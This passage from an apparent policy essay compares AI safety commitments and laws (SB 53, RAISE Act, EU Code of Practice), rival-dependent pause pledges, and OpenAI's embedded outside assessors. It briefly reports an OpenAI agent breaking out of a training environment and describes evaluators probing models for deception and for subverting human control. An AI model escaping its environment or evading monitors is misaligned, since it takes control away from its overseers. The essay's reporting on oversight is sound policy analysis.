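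They preferred the third, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. Their first reaction had been rather negative, and they still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than others partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They added that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

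Their verdict is reasonable, but Anthropic had a fourth option: it could have kept a smaller promise, such as a pause of up to three months regardless of what rivals did. If the company would lose 30 from a short pause and 40 from breaking the promise, it has reason to keep the promise. This would apply the affordable-loss rule to the company's lead, which is the only thing at stake that belongs to the company. Three months would not be long enough to build security against a hostile state, but it might be enough to fix a filter or finish an investigation, and people would have more reason to believe the promise.

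### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act now turn some of these promises into legal duties. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it, so has to show compliance another way.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
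| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the regulator and follow it, with a public summary where necessary |
| Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | No | No | Yes, by criteria the company sets |
| Estimate when models will reach the next risk level | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

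SB 53's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act is similar. An earlier version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators removed the ban from the final law.

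The Code of Practice is the only one of the three to combine a trigger with a forecast. A company that signs it must define risk levels and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The regulator can later compare the estimate with what happened, which makes it harder for a company to change its forecast without anyone noticing.

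SB 53 is better at preventing a company from secretly breaking its safety framework than from openly weakening it. A company can replace a strict framework with a looser one if it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that fears penalties for missing its own standards also has a reason to set lower ones.

Developers have also begun to write separate documents for legal compliance. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) introduced its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to explain how its practices align with the California and EU rules. According to that document, the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires.

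A company has a good practical reason to keep a separate document from the one the law requires, since the laws use fixed definitions and the company may want to cover other dangers. But the duty to follow a framework may then apply only to the legally required document, and the more ambitious promises may be in the separate one. California's ban on misleading statements might still cover those promises if the company misrepresented how it was managing the risk.

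The American fines are also small. A $1 million fine is one two-millionth of the value of a $2 trillion company, so the fine alone would never justify a costly pause. A European fine could be large enough to matter. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could have to pay 3 percent of it, or $1.5 billion.

In the best-known alleged breach, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and its framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied.

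OpenAI's framework mentions long periods of independent work in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards. Both readings are therefore possible, and OpenAI, which wrote the text, was also the first to interpret it. A court or regulator could settle the matter, but none appears to have done so. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have been fined under any of these laws. That isn't strong evidence of compliance, because New York's law has not taken effect and the EU has been able to issue fines for only four months.

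In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI wants mandatory federal requirements based on capabilities, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. It also endorsed some California bills it had not supported before, citing the recent jump in capabilities.

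A company that knows it will be tempted to break a promise has good reason to ask for a law that would stop it. But asking commits it to little until Congress acts. Lehane also said the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to slow or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough, and OpenAI has been rewriting that framework since August.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Without a law, companies can promise to be careful if their rivals are careful too. An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains three such commitments. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's AI research threshold.

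If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as long as necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. Third, it will make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has, if it could adopt that safeguard at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

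The first two commitments leave a large gap. If one competitor is close behind and nobody outside it knows how good its safeguards are, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that every competitor is careful, so it has not committed to any delay. This is probably the usual situation. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which scenario applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

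The gap has mattered more since November, when Anthropic declared the research threshold met because of models it expected to build. Anthropic does not appear to have announced that either of the first two scenarios applies.

A promise to match careful rivals can also leave everyone waiting. If two companies each promise to be as careful as the other, both must stay careful if they start out that way, but neither breaks its promise if both start out careless. One of them has to go first, or they have to agree on a standard.

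OpenAI proposed a shared standard on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

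OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If the model gives each correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. If it gives each one half, its perplexity is 2, so a lower score is better.

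Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't saturate as quickly as an exam. OpenAI's chief scientist had published the company's scores a week earlier, which gives other companies something to compare theirs with. But perplexity depends on the text, so companies would have to agree on a test that nobody had trained on. Perplexity can also miss important changes, as the unemployment rate did when the Federal Reserve used it as a threshold. A developer can make a model much more useful, or more dangerous, by giving it tools or training it to carry out long tasks, without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

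The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real danger but harder to measure. As Constantin notes, OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

### Is a pact like this an effectual partnership?

An effectual partner puts in a stake, as the office manager does by paying for a month of lunches, so everyone else has one less thing to predict. Developers could do something similar, for example by depositing money that they would lose if they broke the agreement, or by letting inspectors chosen by their rivals see their training runs.

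The earlier example shows how this could help. A pause costs the developer 20 if its rival also pauses and 100 if it doesn't, while breaking the promise costs 40. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, the expected cost of pausing is

20q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 80q

Pausing has an expected cost below 40 only if q is above 75 percent. If the developer is 60 percent sure of its rival, the expected cost is 52, so it breaks its promise. If the rival's deposit raises that confidence to 90 percent, the expected cost falls to 28 and the developer keeps its promise, so the deposit changes the developer's decision as well as the rival's.

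In September, when one of its AI agents broke out of a training environment, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". Having paused once makes its proposal more believable than one from a company that had never slowed down. But OpenAI would lose nothing further by refusing to pause next time.

The comparison with effectuation fails in a more important way over who has to join. The cook can build her business with whoever turns up, but a safety pact may depend on the developer least willing to join. Suppose there are three rivals, each 90 percent likely to pause, and the pause costs only 20 if all of them do. The chance that all three pause is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, which raises the expected cost to about 42. The developer now breaks its promise, even though each rival is as reliable as the single rival was.

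Effectual partners also share in the venture's success, whereas a developer that pauses may lose its customers to other developers. A partner in the cook's business can leave when it reaches its affordable loss without doing much harm, but a developer that leaves a pact gives the rest a reason to leave as well.

The partners' freedom to change the goal is another problem. The cook's business can become a delivery service if that suits everyone involved, but developers negotiating a safety threshold might settle on one that suits them but is too weak to protect the public. OpenAI accepts that society has to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because regulators are usually suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products.

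### Outside assessors at OpenAI

A pact needs someone to check it, and OpenAI has begun giving outsiders access. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced the first phase on November 16, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations for it.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has the broadest remit. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing how well OpenAI's own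 tests catch deception and manipulation.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work, though he considers all four organisations good choices.

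The rules on publication are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

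The four organisations have much less access than an employee does. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who have something to report from contacting the team.

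OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. The pledge may be a small case of time inconsistency, since Altman made it when public concern was high and the company had to provide the access two months later. If the next phase is broader, the shortfall will look more like a slow start.

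Anthropic's rules for reviewing its Risk Reports are stricter in some respects. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Together, they see the whole report except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and they may criticise the company publicly as long as they protect confidential information. But they review a document Anthropic wrote, whereas Apollo and METR can examine OpenAI's models and training records for themselves.

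Assessors make it more likely that outsiders will learn of a broken promise, but they don't reduce what a developer loses by pausing, and the published terms don't let them stop a training run. They would be most useful alongside a law or pact that penalised the breaches they found. The assessors may also have left before OpenAI next has to choose between a safeguard and a release, because Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months.
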